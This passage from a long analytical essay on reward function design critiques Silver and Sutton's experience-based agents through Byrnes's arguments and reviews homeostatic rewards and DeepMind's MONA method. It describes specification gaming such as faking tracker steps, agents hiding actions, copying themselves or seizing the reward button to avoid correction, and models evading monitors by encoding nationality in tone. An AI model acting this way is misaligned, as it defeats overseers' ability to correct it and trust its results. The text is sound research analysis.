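Still, patches can work without closing every loophole. Borrowing a dog is more trouble than using a paint shaker, and after enough patches the easiest way to produce the right readings may be to get the user to go for a walk. Patching then protects her against an agent of limited ability, but a more capable agent has more tricks to choose from and finds each of them easier.

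The problem could also be fixed if somebody notices it. If the user finds her tracker in the garage and gives a rating of 1, changing the weights on steps and sleep still won't help, but a developer could add a measurement. Silver and Sutton's reward network also takes the user's conversation as input, so it could learn to give no reward for steps on days when she complains about the shaker.

It would then reward the absence of complaints. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds wise and the second foolish, because a reward function can react only to lies that somebody detects. If the user discovers the shaker with probability p, and discovery lowers her rating from 8 to 1, her average rating is 8 − 7p. Hiding the shaker better, so that p falls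 from 0.5 to 0.1, raises the average from 4.5 to 7.3.

On DeepMind's podcast, Silver suggested using people's signs of happiness and distress as a richer reward signal, though he added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could get more reward by forcing people to show them, or by altering the people.

That leaves a reward that depends on something other than the agent's outward behaviour. Byrnes thinks human social drives work this way, and *Reward Function Design*, his companion guide for researchers, cites them as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist.

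### Gameable or dangerous

Byrnes supports his first premise mainly with examples and an offer to explain how an agent could game any reward function someone writes down. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could force her to exercise without end and stop her from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money around the world in case the money was useful, and bribe or threaten the examiner.

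These examples make the premise plausible for the measurements Silver and Sutton list, though they can't prove it for every possible reward function. The examples also differ greatly in harm. The paint shaker wastes the user's time, while endless forced exercise is imprisonment and torture. A reward function that is easy to game can still be fairly safe if the agent never does anything more harmful than using the paint shaker.

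*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how the danger depends on ability by comparing two ignorant robots. One acts at random, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent (far more capable than people) and maximises an arbitrary function of what its camera sees. It would rearrange the world to produce images that score highly, and people would be unlikely to survive. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

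There is a proof that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising almost any fixed reward for outcomes will end in catastrophe. To avoid this, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent whose abilities are limited by the right amount is safe and valuable.

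The health assistant's user supplies very little information. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so a year of weekly ratings carries at most 173 bits, about as much as 22 characters of plain text. Nearly everything the reward network knows about what she wants would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on human writing.

The theorem does not settle the case against Silver and Sutton, because it assumes that the reward stays fixed and that designers choose it without knowing which loopholes the agent's surroundings contain. Feedback relaxes both assumptions. When the user complains about the shaker, she reports a loophole in her own garage. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a reward function revised after her complaint, and it leaves open whether such revisions would make the agent safe or come in time.

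*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that slightly confusing a means with an end can produce severe misalignment in environments where the agent can't often reach the truly rewarding situations, but can often reach situations that lead to good things and bring little reward themselves. Suppose a user loves running marathons, which she can do only rarely, and finds signing up for them a chore. If the reward function gives some credit for signing up, the assistant might enter her in races all year without ever getting her to run one. Two-level adjustment risks this mistake because it deliberately rewards steps and sleep as means to the user's satisfaction.

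One remedy is to optimise the reward less strongly. For example, when developers train a language model on human ratings, they often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without that penalty, the model can end up repeating a word such as "bean" over and over because the program that predicts the ratings scores it highly. Some researchers find it reassuring that this output is useless but harmless.

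*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, June 2025) argues that today's reinforcement learning fails harmlessly under optimisation pressure only because it is weak. A stronger algorithm with the same flawed reward would produce an agent that competently pursued a strange goal. Byrnes also thinks gentle optimisation suits a language model only because the model has already learned how to behave. He argues that an agent that has to learn everything from reward would learn almost nothing this way.

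Shortening the agent's horizon is another remedy, and Byrnes accepts that it might help. Suppose the assistant could give up 1 point a day for a year while it acquires money and influence, and then earn an extra 10 points a day for ever. With a daily γ of 0.9, the discounted loss is about 10 points and the discounted gain is almost zero. With a γ of 0.999, the loss is about 306 points and the gain about 6,940. But an agent with a short horizon can't make the plans over months and years that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind were meanwhile studying a method, MONA, to keep agents from carrying out long plans that people don't understand.

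The first premise is therefore convincing about which of all possible plans would earn the most reward. It is less convincing as a claim that every agent with such a reward function is dangerous, because weak or short-sighted agents may never find the worst plans. Those limits would no longer protect people if Silver and Sutton's agents became as capable and far-sighted as intended.

### Repairing an agent that expects repairs

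Byrnes calls the ordinary way of fixing these systems "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like what they see, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Sony's engineers did this when their driving agent wouldn't overtake. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working, and making money, for quite a while.

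He expects adjusting the reward function to fail once agents plan well enough to treat their developers as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change it could hide what it is doing or copy itself to a computer they don't control. At a sleep weight of 0.5, the health assistant earns 22 more points a day from shaking than from coaching, so it gains 22 points for every extra day it keeps the shaking hidden.

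An intelligent agent has this incentive only if it judges the future by its present reward function. If it instead judged the future by the reward it expected to receive under the new function, it would have no reason to resist a change that made reward easier to get.

One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that an agent would learn to force praise out of people, because its clumsy attempts while it was still weak would earn complaints and teach it to stop trying. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad, and still discovers when to sacrifice it. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because AlphaZero can lose its queen in millions of practice games without lasting consequences. An assistant would have to practise coercion in a simulator, or predict outcomes accurately enough to succeed on one of its first real attempts.

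Another commenter suggested that a sympathetic reader might defend Silver by conceding that the alignment problem is real and that his sketch doesn't solve it, but arguing that researchers will have time to improve on it before agents can do irreparable damage. Byrnes replied that nobody can know the problem is solvable until someone solves it. He also expects developers to waste the warnings they get. If they caught an agent trying to conceal something, they would retrain it until they no longer saw such attempts, and then congratulate themselves. How much time researchers have depends on whether agents that hide things badly appear long before agents that hide them well.

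### Whether capable agents will have to stop gaming

A longer exchange under Byrnes's post was about whether developers will have to solve specification gaming anyway. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two language models from 2025 that gamed their tasks. If a company used a million such models for AI research, they might produce worthless papers that looked good and worthless code that passed its tests. Progress would then stall until someone fixed the gaming, and the fix might also make the agents safe.

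Byrnes thinks companies can get around this with a reward button. The owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and stayed in the bank for a while. The agent must be able to learn from very rare rewards, which he expects of any highly capable agent. The arrangement works as long as the owner controls the reward, and he compares it to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then demanding obedience in return for more.

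The user originally wanted to climb the stairs to her flat without stopping. If the assistant earned reward only when she did this and pressed the button, it would also earn nothing by using the paint shaker or the dog. But it might wait months for its first reward, and a sufficiently capable assistant could take the button.

The commenter is probably right that companies will fix the kinds of gaming their customers eventually notice. That doesn't help with gaming that nobody notices, so useful agents could still be unsafe. Byrnes and the commenter disagreed most about whether agents controlled in this way could do alignment research. Byrnes thinks the agents would learn to produce whatever convinced their owners, and he cites the field's long-running disputes as proof that wrong arguments about alignment can convince people. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier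 than finding one. If so, controlled agents could help solve the problem before they became too capable for the controls to work.

### Where concern for people would come from

Byrnes illustrates his fourth premise with a man called Ahmed who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that people who queue get ice cream. That is useful if the observer wants some, but it doesn't make the observer want to join Ahmed or see him happy. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others and to care about their wellbeing. Byrnes thinks they mistake this pull for a natural result of understanding other people, when it comes from their innate reward function.

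On this view, the health assistant learns that its user is exhausted in the same way it learns that her phone needs charging. It treats her well when that leads to reward. If kindness leads to reward in 95 percent of situations, Byrnes sees no reason to expect kindness in the other 5 percent.

Sutton regards this kind of suspicion as prejudice. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat comes from AIs themselves or whether people project it onto them as "the other". At a conference in September 2025, he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and stirred up by certain organizations and people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

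Byrnes distrusts these agents because of how they learn, not because they are strange or new, so Sutton's criticism doesn't apply to him. Silver and Sutton also start from how the agents learn when they predict what such agents will achieve. The motives of people who warn about AI don't affect whether any of the four premises is true. Byrnes also argues that agents won't necessarily cooperate just because they could. European settlers could have profited from trading fairly with Native Americans, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take what they had.

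### Agents built on language models

The fourth premise is weakest for agents that begin as language models. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (December 2025) describes a culture clash between researchers who expect powerful AIs to be ruthless and others who point out that people and language models generally aren't.

Byrnes is in the first group, but he accepts that a language model that seems kind is probably not hiding a plot. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, and the models then output the words they predict. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that the models pick up human habits this way, along with human abilities. People can't copy behavior so directly, because seeing someone skateboard doesn't send commands to the viewer's legs. They imitate others when they want to, and Byrnes traces that desire to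 reward.

He uses invented numbers to illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained model might have 1 chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a difficult proof. Training it to imitate human text raises the chance to 0.1 percent, human ratings raise it to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 percent. Imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or about 95 percent.

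But we can't infer much from this about what the model will try to do. A small change in those terms might be enough to turn an honest model into one that cheats whenever cheating works. Byrnes himself thinks reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models more competent but less trustworthy, and he cites experienced users who found that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* quotes a former head of Alibaba's Qwen models, who warns that reward hacking becomes "much more dangerous" once a model has meaningful access to tools.

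In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that starting from a language model only postpones the problem. He knows of two ways for an AI to do something difficult: it can imitate people who know how, or it can search for actions that achieve its goal. He thinks only search can take an AI far beyond what people already know. Superintelligence would therefore come either from a new kind of agent or from language models that had come to depend on search, and he expects both to be ruthless by default.

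Commenters objected that he had left out a combination of the two. A growing share of language models' ability already comes from reinforcement learning, and a model that first learned human habits might keep human-like goals as it got better at achieving them. One commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could preserve a good character by continually training for it. That commenter also noted that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

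Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of language models live in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years and have to invent new sciences. They would need some test of which ideas to keep, and every update based on that test would dilute what they had learned from human writing, until the test determined everything. He doubted that language models as he knew them could make such progress.

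Dilution isn't inevitable, because developers decide what goes into the updates. If a tenth of all training continued to reward good character, that training would keep some influence. But a person or another model would have to judge the agent's character from its actions, and could penalise only the lies that were discovered. Human habits give an agent a much better start than the health assistant had, and they might also make it less inclined to look for ways to get round the judge. Experiments are needed to find out how long those habits would survive heavy reinforcement learning.

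A reassuring answer would not apply to the agents that Silver's company plans to build. Its investors say these agents will never imitate people. If so, the agents will have no human habits to keep, and Byrnes's fourth premise will apply to them in full.

### The unwritten reward function

Byrnes is less pessimistic than some of his allies, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by selecting innate drives that then shaped what each person learned to want. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects developers to write an agent's innate drives themselves, which removes one source of error. He also thinks an agent could have lasting preferences about how it acts as well as the results, much as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend.

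The reward function is a tiny part of the program, but it has an enormous effect on the agent's behaviour. Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that if AlphaZero's developers had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, it would have become very good at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He thinks there is probably a reward function that would make a powerful agent care about people, but he does not know how to write it.

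## The case for rewards with targets and limits, modelled on the body

Many of the failures described so far involve agents that always have more reward to gain. But for an animal, food stops being rewarding once the body reaches its setpoint. Some researchers want to build artificial agents whose rewards work the same way. Byrnes wants to copy a different part of human biology, the social drives that make most people care about one another.

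### Targets instead of totals

Suppose the health assistant's designers set targets of 9 thousand steps and 8 hours of sleep a day. They square the difference between each reading and its target, then subtract both squares from zero to get the day's score. A day that meets both targets exactly scores 0, and any other day scores less. The table compares this with a plain sum, in which each thousand steps and each hour of sleep earns one point.

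| Policy | Steps recorded (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Plain sum | Score with targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8 | 7 | 15 | −2 |
| Night-time nagging | 12 | 5 | 17 | −18 |
| Staying in bed | 4 | 8 | 12 | −25 |
| Shaking the tracker | 30 | 7 | 37 | −442 |

Ranking by the plain sum puts the paint shaker first and coaching third. Adding targets moves coaching to first and the shaker to last, because 30,000 steps is far too many.

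In the plain sum, another thousand steps always makes up for a lost hour of sleep. A day of 32 thousand steps and no sleep therefore scores 32, more than twice as much as coaching. With targets, the first lost hour lowers the score by 1 point, the second by 3 and the third by 5. Once the user has walked 9 thousand steps, extra walking adds no points to offset those losses.

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that over-optimisation occurs mainly when goals have no limit and designers add them linearly. A goal with a range that counts as "enough" gives an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

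Some goals, such as a company's profit, have no natural target. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends diminishing returns for these goals, so that each further gain counts for less. If the reward is the logarithm of profit, going from 1 million to 2 million adds as much reward as going from 10 million to 20 million. This encourages an agent to balance several such goals, but it doesn't give the agent a stopping point.

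### Agents with simulated bodies

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, an agent that had reached its setpoint could stay there by doing nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, made the problem more lifelike. Their agent's internal levels changed constantly, and it got tired from moving and from going too long without sleep. It lived in a flat enclosure with several resources at fixed places. It started with the formula for its drive, but had to learn how its body reacted to each action and where to find what it lacked. By the end of training, it predicted smaller future deviations when it was near the resource it needed. The researchers also proved that maximising reward still minimises discounted deviation in continuous time.

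The follow-up by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, used two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2. After 6,000 steps of learning, the agent was beginning to hold the first level near its setpoint, and by 8,000 the second level was approaching its own. By 14,000 the agent's behaviour had settled, and it walked straight to whichever resource it was short of. Early in training, however, both levels had fallen below zero, which an animal would not have survived.

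The choice of reward seems to matter. Laurencon and colleagues review earlier work in which Yoshida and others found that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not teach it to regulate its internal state. But in these simulations the resources never moved or ran out, and the agent could not alter its own body's readings. The results show that an agent can learn from homeostatic reward, but they don't test whether it would be safe.

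Learning from this kind of reward can also be hard. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, in nine configurations, on a small grid containing food. Each configuration was trained from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time, and the layout changed between training and testing. When more food was always better, the best configurations scored 19.9, as high as a program of hand-written rules. When both too little and too much food brought penalties, all nine scored between −90.7 and −92.4, close to the −90.75 scored by an agent choosing at random. The hand-written rules scored 8.20.

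The rules show that the task was solvable, so the trained agents failed to learn something fairly simple. Keeping the same layout for training and testing raised the best score only to −72.9. Laurencon and colleagues' agents had an easier task, because the resources stayed in place and the algorithm was built around the drive formula. Longer training or a better algorithm might have helped Pihlakas's agents succeed too, but designers can't assume that a standard learner will learn the behaviour a target describes.

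### Language models told to hold a level

Language models already have the concept of a target, so one might expect them to do better. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one number near a target. At each step the number moved up or down at random, slightly more often down, and the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point for every unit it added. If the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model also lost ten points for every unit of the deviation.

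Each model received the rules, the current readings and a full history of its actions and rewards. Each did ten runs of 100 steps. Both mostly succeeded, and they added nothing when the number was too high.

They did much worse with two independent numbers. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their target of 100 for 41 steps, then began adding to the second at nearly every step, whether or not it was below target. The second number finished 227 above the target. On the last step, the model earned 3 points for adding to it and lost about 2,270 for the excess.

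In another run, the agent increased the dose by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units in a step. The number ended almost 11,000 above its target, with a penalty of about 110,000 points a step. It could fall only if the agent did nothing, and then by about one unit a step on average, so returning to the target would have taken thousands of steps.

A third task replaced the targets with two totals, each with diminishing returns, and penalised imbalance between them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten available units into the first total at every step from the eleventh onward. Under the published reward formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, compared with about 6.3 if they had gone into the second total. By then, the penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points a step. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but some runs still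 failed.

These results show that a model can understand a target, keep to it for dozens of steps and then stop. The failures are not specification gaming, because the models lost reward by behaving this way. The results also don't show what training on a reward with targets would do, since the models only read about their rewards in a prompt.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples and the raw logs but no overall failure rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. They don't claim to know the cause. One possible explanation they give is that a model starts to copy its own recent answers, so after a few increases in a row it keeps increasing. Another is that developers train models on a linear sum of rewards, which makes it acceptable to neglect one goal for the sake of another. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, which they wrote with Datta Gupta, adds that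 models usually don't recover after they have gone wrong.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes similar failures in a longer test, a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with the model running out of room for its history, and the models in *BioBlue* also had plenty of room left. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both tests, so newer models may hold a target for longer, but an assistant looking after someone for years would need to hold one for far more than 100 steps.

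### What an agent can still gain at its target

Reaching a target does not remove every reason to seek more control. Suppose the user walks 6 thousand steps one day and 12 thousand the next. Her average is exactly 9 thousand, but she misses the target by 3 every day, which costs the assistant 9 points each time. It could avoid that cost by stopping her from going on long walks and pushing her out of the door on quiet days. In general, the average squared deviation is

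(average level − target)² + variance

so an agent that has already got the average right can still gain by making the user's life more regular.

Designers can reduce this incentive with a band around the target in which deviations carry no penalty, as *BioBlue* does. If the band is 3 thousand steps wide on either side, the user can alternate between 6 and 12 thousand without any penalty. But she might still get flu or fly to visit her sister. If such interruptions reduce the assistant's reward by an average of 0.1 points a day, the losses add up to about 100 points over the whole future with a daily γ of 0.999. The assistant would give up almost that much reward to prevent them. It might buy spare equipment, hide her passport or make sure that nobody could switch it off.

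The 100 points are also the most it could gain, because no amount of money or influence can push the score above 0. An agent with a linear reward has no such limit. The limit is an advantage, and penalizing effort would strengthen it. Pihlakas lists laziness among the traits a safe agent should have. But the protection depends on taking control requiring a lot of effort, and a very capable agent might need very little.

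Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't guarantee that its helpers will have limited goals either. The agent could build another program to protect its target without much regard for how that program behaves. Pihlakas plans a test in which an agent must choose between creating well-behaved helpers and creating ones that maximise one thing without limit.

### Fooling the sensor and choosing the target

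The paint shaker scored badly in the table only because it ran for too long. If the robot stops it at exactly 9 thousand steps, the day scores −1, which is better than the −2 for honest coaching. Changing the target doesn't help, because the robot can stop the shaker at any number of steps. Byrnes objects that every reward function built from such measurements favours some form of cheating, and his objection therefore still applies.

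A target limits how much an agent cheats. An agent that maximises steps gains by shaking the tracker all day, and perhaps by collecting more trackers, whereas one with a target of 9,000 steps has no use for more and stops there. But the user still gets no exercise, and the agent has no further reason to encourage her. The body checks sweetness against later signals from the gut and blood. Designers could similarly check the step count against a monthly fitness test, which would be harder to fake.

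Someone must also choose the targets. Evolution set the body's targets, but nobody knows exactly how far this user should walk, and with her bad knee the right target might be 3,000 steps. If the target is wrongly set at 9,000, the assistant will hurt her knee, though probably less than an assistant rewarded for every extra step. The designers must also decide how many missing steps are as bad as an hour of lost sleep. If they measured walking in single steps instead of thousands, every squared deviation from the step target would be a million times larger, and they would have to adjust the weights to compensate.

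Silver and Sutton's scheme could use targets. If the user complained about her knee, her feedback could lower the step target, which is easier to understand than a change to one of a hundred weights. But she cares about many things besides walking and sleeping, and each would need a target, a sensor and a weight. Laurencon and colleagues warn that having many internal variables can keep a homeostatic agent from learning.

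### Regulating for someone else

An animal that regulates its own body badly enough dies, but the health assistant is meant to regulate its user's body and is unharmed if she becomes ill. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) studies what would lead one homeostatic agent to look after another.

The simplest test was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent had food, and at each step it could either eat or pass food to a partner that had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 10 percent chance of dropping from high to low at each step. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

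| What the agent with food had | What it did |
|---|---|
| Only its own drive | Rarely passed food |
| Its own drive and a view of its partner's energy | Rarely passed food |
| Half its partner's drive added to its own, but no view of its partner's energy | Passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it |
| Half its partner's drive added to its own, and a view of its partner's energy | Passed food mainly when its partner needed it |

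In two further tests, where the agents had to carry food to each other, an agent that could see its partner's need again did nothing about it unless the need also affected its own reward. This fits Byrnes's claim that learning what other people want doesn't make an agent care about them. The helping is not very surprising, because the researchers had put it into the reward function. The more useful finding is that helping well required both a reason to help and accurate information about the need.

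Extra food did the partner no harm in the simplest test, but it could harm a person. In a comment on the post by Pihlakas and colleagues, one of them points out that an agent trying to be helpful could violate someone else's homeostasis, for example by overfeeding them or making them excessively happy. A health assistant would therefore need targets for its user and reliable information about her condition. The simulated agents could read their partner's energy directly, but the assistant would have to rely on trackers, reports and behaviour, all of which can mislead it.

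Copying the body too closely would create another problem, because the assistant would have needs of its own that could conflict with the user's. In Yoshida and Man's work, each agent has a body that it must maintain, and it gives its partner's drive half the weight of its own. An assistant built this way would usually put its own needs first. Designers could instead give the assistant no needs and reward it only for meeting the user's. It would then have no built-in drive to survive, but it would still have a reason to keep itself running if it had to be running to earn reward.

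### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Most people's concern for others seems to respond more to their own thoughts about a person than to signals from that person's body. Someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover, or feel better after deciding not to tell it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suggests that the human brain's reward function responds to thoughts in the planning system as well as to what the body does or senses. He calls such a reward function non-behaviorist.

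In a machine, this might work through a probe, a small program that reads the agent's internal activity. When the health assistant's planning turns to strapping the tracker to the shaker, the probe detects that the plan involves deceiving the user, and the reward function gives a penalty before the robot has moved. The agent's value function learns from the penalty, so plans of this kind become less attractive, even if the user would never have found out.

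A reward of this kind could also make the agent care about the user herself instead of her step count, if a probe could identify thoughts about her wellbeing and the reward function responded to them in the right way.

Nobody has built this. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows how this part of the human reward function works. So the proposal has no formula comparable to the homeostatic drive, and no experiments like those with simulated bodies. Yoshida and Man's agents aren't an example of it, because their reward depends on the partner's energy rather than on the agents' own thoughts about it.

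The probe could also be fooled. If the agent loses reward whenever the probe detects a deceptive thought, training favours both honest plans and deceptive plans that the probe misses. The agent is again penalised for getting caught lying, but by the probe instead of the user. The probe's advantage is that it can catch a plan before the agent acts, but it has to keep working as the agent learns new ways of thinking.

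An agent that plans well might also change its own drives. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the drug would be rewarding. Some people with an alcohol problem go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to match their plans. An agent might likewise try to protect its compassion or to remove it as an inconvenience, depending on what it had learned to value by the time it could make the change.

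Even a perfect copy of human social drives would not guarantee that an AI treats people well. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people have drives that make them care about others for their own sake. The European settlers who killed or enslaved Native Americans presumably had these drives too. People often care most about family, friends and those who seem familiar. An AI's designers would have to extend that concern to everyone the AI could affect, so they would need to decide which human drives to copy and which to change.

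## The case for keeping human judgement inside the objective

In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user's opinion affects the health assistant only by changing the weights in its reward function. Some researchers want human judgement to have more influence. One proposal adds a person's view of each step to the reward itself. Another has the agent treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what people want.

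### Approval before the results are in

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method they developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step because of reward that arrives much later, whether or not anybody understands why the step helped. MONA trains the agent as if the discount factor γ were 0, so later reward never strengthens an earlier step. An agent trained only on immediate measurements would be too short-sighted for most jobs, so an overseer also scores each step by how useful it looks for the future. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest total of

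immediate reward + approval

The overseer has to predict where the step will lead, and must not wait to see what happens.

Suppose the health assistant earns one point for every thousand recorded steps. On Monday it can either suggest a walk or order a paint shaker. The walk brings 8 points on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. Ordering the shaker brings 4 on Monday, because the user gets no coaching, and 30 on Tuesday. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with a γ of 0.9, the walk is worth 15.2 points and the shaker 31. Under MONA, the overseer gives the walk 7 points for its likely benefits. It gives the shaker 0 because it sees no obvious connection with fitness, and it doesn't have to work out what the shaker is for. Adding these to Monday's points gives the walk 15 and the shaker 4.

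If the garage already contains a paint shaker, the trick takes only one step and earns 30 points immediately. Coaching is then the better choice only if the overseer recognises the trick and scores it below −15. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent this single-step reward hacking. The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer about its proposed step. They consider these problems easier than multi-step hacking, because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and designers can make the steps small enough to judge.

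### Testing MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. MONA received less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests that the model never saw.

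In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

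The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and to base its decision on that tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

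The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed data released by the original team. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

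In that comparison, the approval came from a program that already had the intended solution. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The trials were small, mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. They don't show whether longer training would bring back the ability to do the task, the cheating or both.

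In one variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen model then made from it. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model detected it. Short-sighted training was therefore not enough by itself, because cheating returned once approval depended on results. Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend on results, so adding MONA to their scheme would mean giving up some of what they value in it.

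These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for a particular kind of cheating. They are weaker evidence about human judgement, since programs supplied the approval in all three. They also don't measure how much is lost through missed discoveries, because the researchers built the environments to contain tempting ways to cheat, and none contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have rejected.

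In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. That advice is now dated, since reward hacking became increasingly evident during early and mid-2025, according to findings by the evaluator METR. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites those findings and lists a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. MONA would still help only with hacks that take several steps to set up.

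### Which discoveries would be lost

MONA brings back human prejudgement, which Silver and Sutton reject because it limits what an agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues largely accept the objection, and write that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised people.

But an overseer can approve a good idea that she would never have had. A fitness coach, for example, might need a week to write a training plan that she could recognise as good in ten minutes. The agent could also explain its idea before the overseer scored it, though this would give it another chance to mislead her. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each new situation, an agent that optimises the approval perfectly earns at least as much reward as the expert.

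MONA's approval requirement would make a Go agent play much worse while protecting against very little, because the reward is exact and losing a practice game harms nobody. The same is true for agents that write formal proofs.

Fitness coaching, teaching Spanish and booking restaurants would suffer much less, because good steps in these tasks usually make sense to an overseer. Overseers would make mistakes, but many would be easy to undo. Commenting on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about *MONA*, one reader worried that the agent would learn actions that looked good but achieved nothing. Another commenter replied that an overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, but could then approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. They also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click,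 which would catch many simple errors.

Drug discovery is a harder case. A chemist may doubt that an odd molecule will work and still approve testing it in a dish, because the test is cheap and the result would be informative. She only has to understand why the experiment is worth doing, which is much easier than predicting its outcome. So MONA would allow many surprising discoveries, but not a long research programme whose individual steps look pointless until the end.

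The two sides have the most to disagree about when an agent runs a company for profit. A baffling strategy might be brilliant or fraudulent, and the profit figures could look the same for years either way. Keeping human judgement in the objective seems worth the loss of some brilliant strategies here, because the agent's mistakes would harm customers and employees.

Relying on human judgement might also sacrifice less performance over time. An overseer who had studied move 37 after the game, for example, could approve a similar move in the next one. However, the overseer's approval would then depend partly on remembered results. Someone impressed by a day with 30,000 recorded steps might start approving plans that use a paint shaker to raise the step count.

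### The stated reward as a clue

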